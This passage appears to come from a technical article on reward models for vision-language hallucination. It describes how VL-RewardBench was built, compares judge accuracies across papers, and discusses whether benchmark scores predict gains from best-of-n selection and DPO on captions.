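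When they penalised analysis as well, the hallucination rate stayed at about 30%. They suspect that the penalty removed the sentence of analysis that InstructBLIP usually ended with, so the model kept writing after it had run out of accurate details. They also noticed that descriptions became slightly more generic after optimisation, which the hallucination rate doesn't measure.

### How VL-RewardBench is built

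Selection experiments are expensive, so developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks of labelled pairs. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used, with 1,250 pairs, of which 749 concern hallucination, 318 reasoning and 183 general requests. The hallucination pairs come from POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V.

To find difficult pairs, the builders had four small vision-language models judge each existing pair three times, with the responses in random order. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong at least twice. People then checked these and discarded about three quarters, including pairs with a wrong label, two incorrect responses or only a difference in style. The reasoning pairs are new, and their answers come from commercial models.

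Scores on such a benchmark don't measure how often a judge errs on ordinary pairs. Gemini models got more than 95% right on randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, but Gemini 1.5 Pro got 67.2% on the benchmark. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.3%, largely because it was one of the four models whose mistakes were used to choose the pairs.

A reward model trained on the full public RLAIF-V, RLHF-V or POVID dataset may also have learned the labels of some test pairs. This could help explain why *BaseReward*'s model trained only on RLAIF-V got 92.4% of the hallucination pairs right. Developers would have to remove the benchmark's pairs from their training data to find out.

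Scores on the hallucination pairs have risen a lot since 2024. The newer results in the table come from Chen and colleagues, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, *MSRL* (2026) and *Rationale Matters* (2026). The last two papers train reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing.

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy on hallucination pairs | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.6% | *VL-RewardBench* |
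| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 72.5% | *VL-RewardBench* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 52.0% | *MSRL* |
| Skywork-VL Reward (2025) | 79.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| VL-MDR, with 21 criteria (2026) | 75.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| R1-Reward | 85.7% | *MSRL* |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with one trained layer (2026) | 81.0% | *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* |
| Proxy-GRM (2026) | 93.1% | *Rationale Matters* |

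The reward model that scored 81.0% learned from edited web captions. Its training data shares no prompts with the benchmark, so a reward model can score well without such overlap.

Overall scores are harder to compare across papers. *Rationale Matters* reports an overall accuracy of 75.2% for Proxy-GRM, 3.3 points above R1-Reward, so R1-Reward scores 71.9%. But R1-Reward scores about 77% if the category scores in *MSRL* are weighted by the number of pairs. A difference of a few points between papers may only reflect how the overall scores were calculated.

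### Other benchmarks

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 expert-labelled pairs. They cover six areas, including knowledge, reasoning and safety, but hallucination isn't a separate area. The best judges tested in the paper, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 72% right. In 2026, the edited-caption reward model based on Qwen3-VL-32B scored 73.3% on the 4,711 public pairs.

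MM-RLHF-RewardBench is much smaller, with 170 samples according to *DT2IT-MRM*. It has an ordinary accuracy score and a stricter one that counts a prompt as correct only if the reward model ranks all of its pairs correctly. The stricter score is closer to what best-of-$n$ selection requires, because a single overrated response can be selected over a better one.

Some newer benchmarks test whether a judge can select the best of several responses. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) includes one, MR²Bench-Image, with four responses per question. Skywork-VL Reward chose the best response in 52.9% of cases, and Molmo2-4B, a general vision-language model, did so in 61.7%. On VL-RewardBench, Skywork scored higher, with 69.0% against 59.6% for Molmo2, averaged over the three categories. The two benchmarks use different questions, so these results don't show that pairwise accuracy and selection would rank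 the models differently on the same questions. But a developer who relied on VL-RewardBench alone would have chosen the model that did worse at selecting from four responses.

### Does a higher benchmark score mean a larger gain?

The direct evidence conflicts. Li, Wei and colleagues used six prompted judges to choose among eight answers to exam-style questions from MMMU-Pro. Judges that scored higher on VL-RewardBench improved accuracy more. The correlation between score and improvement was 0.95 for answers from Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.91 for answers from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

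These correlations provide little evidence about hallucination. A judge that can solve an exam question itself can easily pick the right answer, so general ability could explain both results. Some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs also come from MMMU-Pro.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* tested selection on captions as well as questions, choosing from 16 candidates generated by Qwen3-VL-2B or 8B, and found that benchmark scores didn't predict the gains from selection. Reward models trained on edited captions scored 66.9% and 68.2% on VL-RewardBench, but the captions they selected contained false objects about as often as the captions Qwen3-VL would normally give. The candidates included better captions, since a perfect selector would have left false objects in only 6% to 9% of captions.

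The researchers then trained the same kind of reward model on 3,462 pairs of the captioning models' own responses, which automatic checks labelled as right or wrong. This model scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, yet it reduced the share of captions with a false object by 5.1 percentage points. CHAIR was used both to label the captions and to measure the improvement, so the gain may not extend beyond COCO's 80 kinds of object.

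The results may conflict partly because the six judges in the 2024 study varied widely in ability, while the three reward models here are within seven points of each other on VL-RewardBench. A very low score does seem to be a warning. The reward model that had learned to prefer human captions over a model's got 36% on Multimodal RewardBench and picked the more hallucinated caption in every selection test. Differences of a few points are much less informative.

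A gain from training is also weak evidence that the reward model was good. In the same paper, one round of DPO on a model's own responses lowered the share of COCO captions with a false object from 44.6% to 39.0% when an edited-caption reward model chose the pairs. The share fell to 41.4% with automatically checked pairs and to 41.2% with random pairs. Random pairs therefore produced more than half of the largest improvement, even though they contained no useful judgement about which caption was better.
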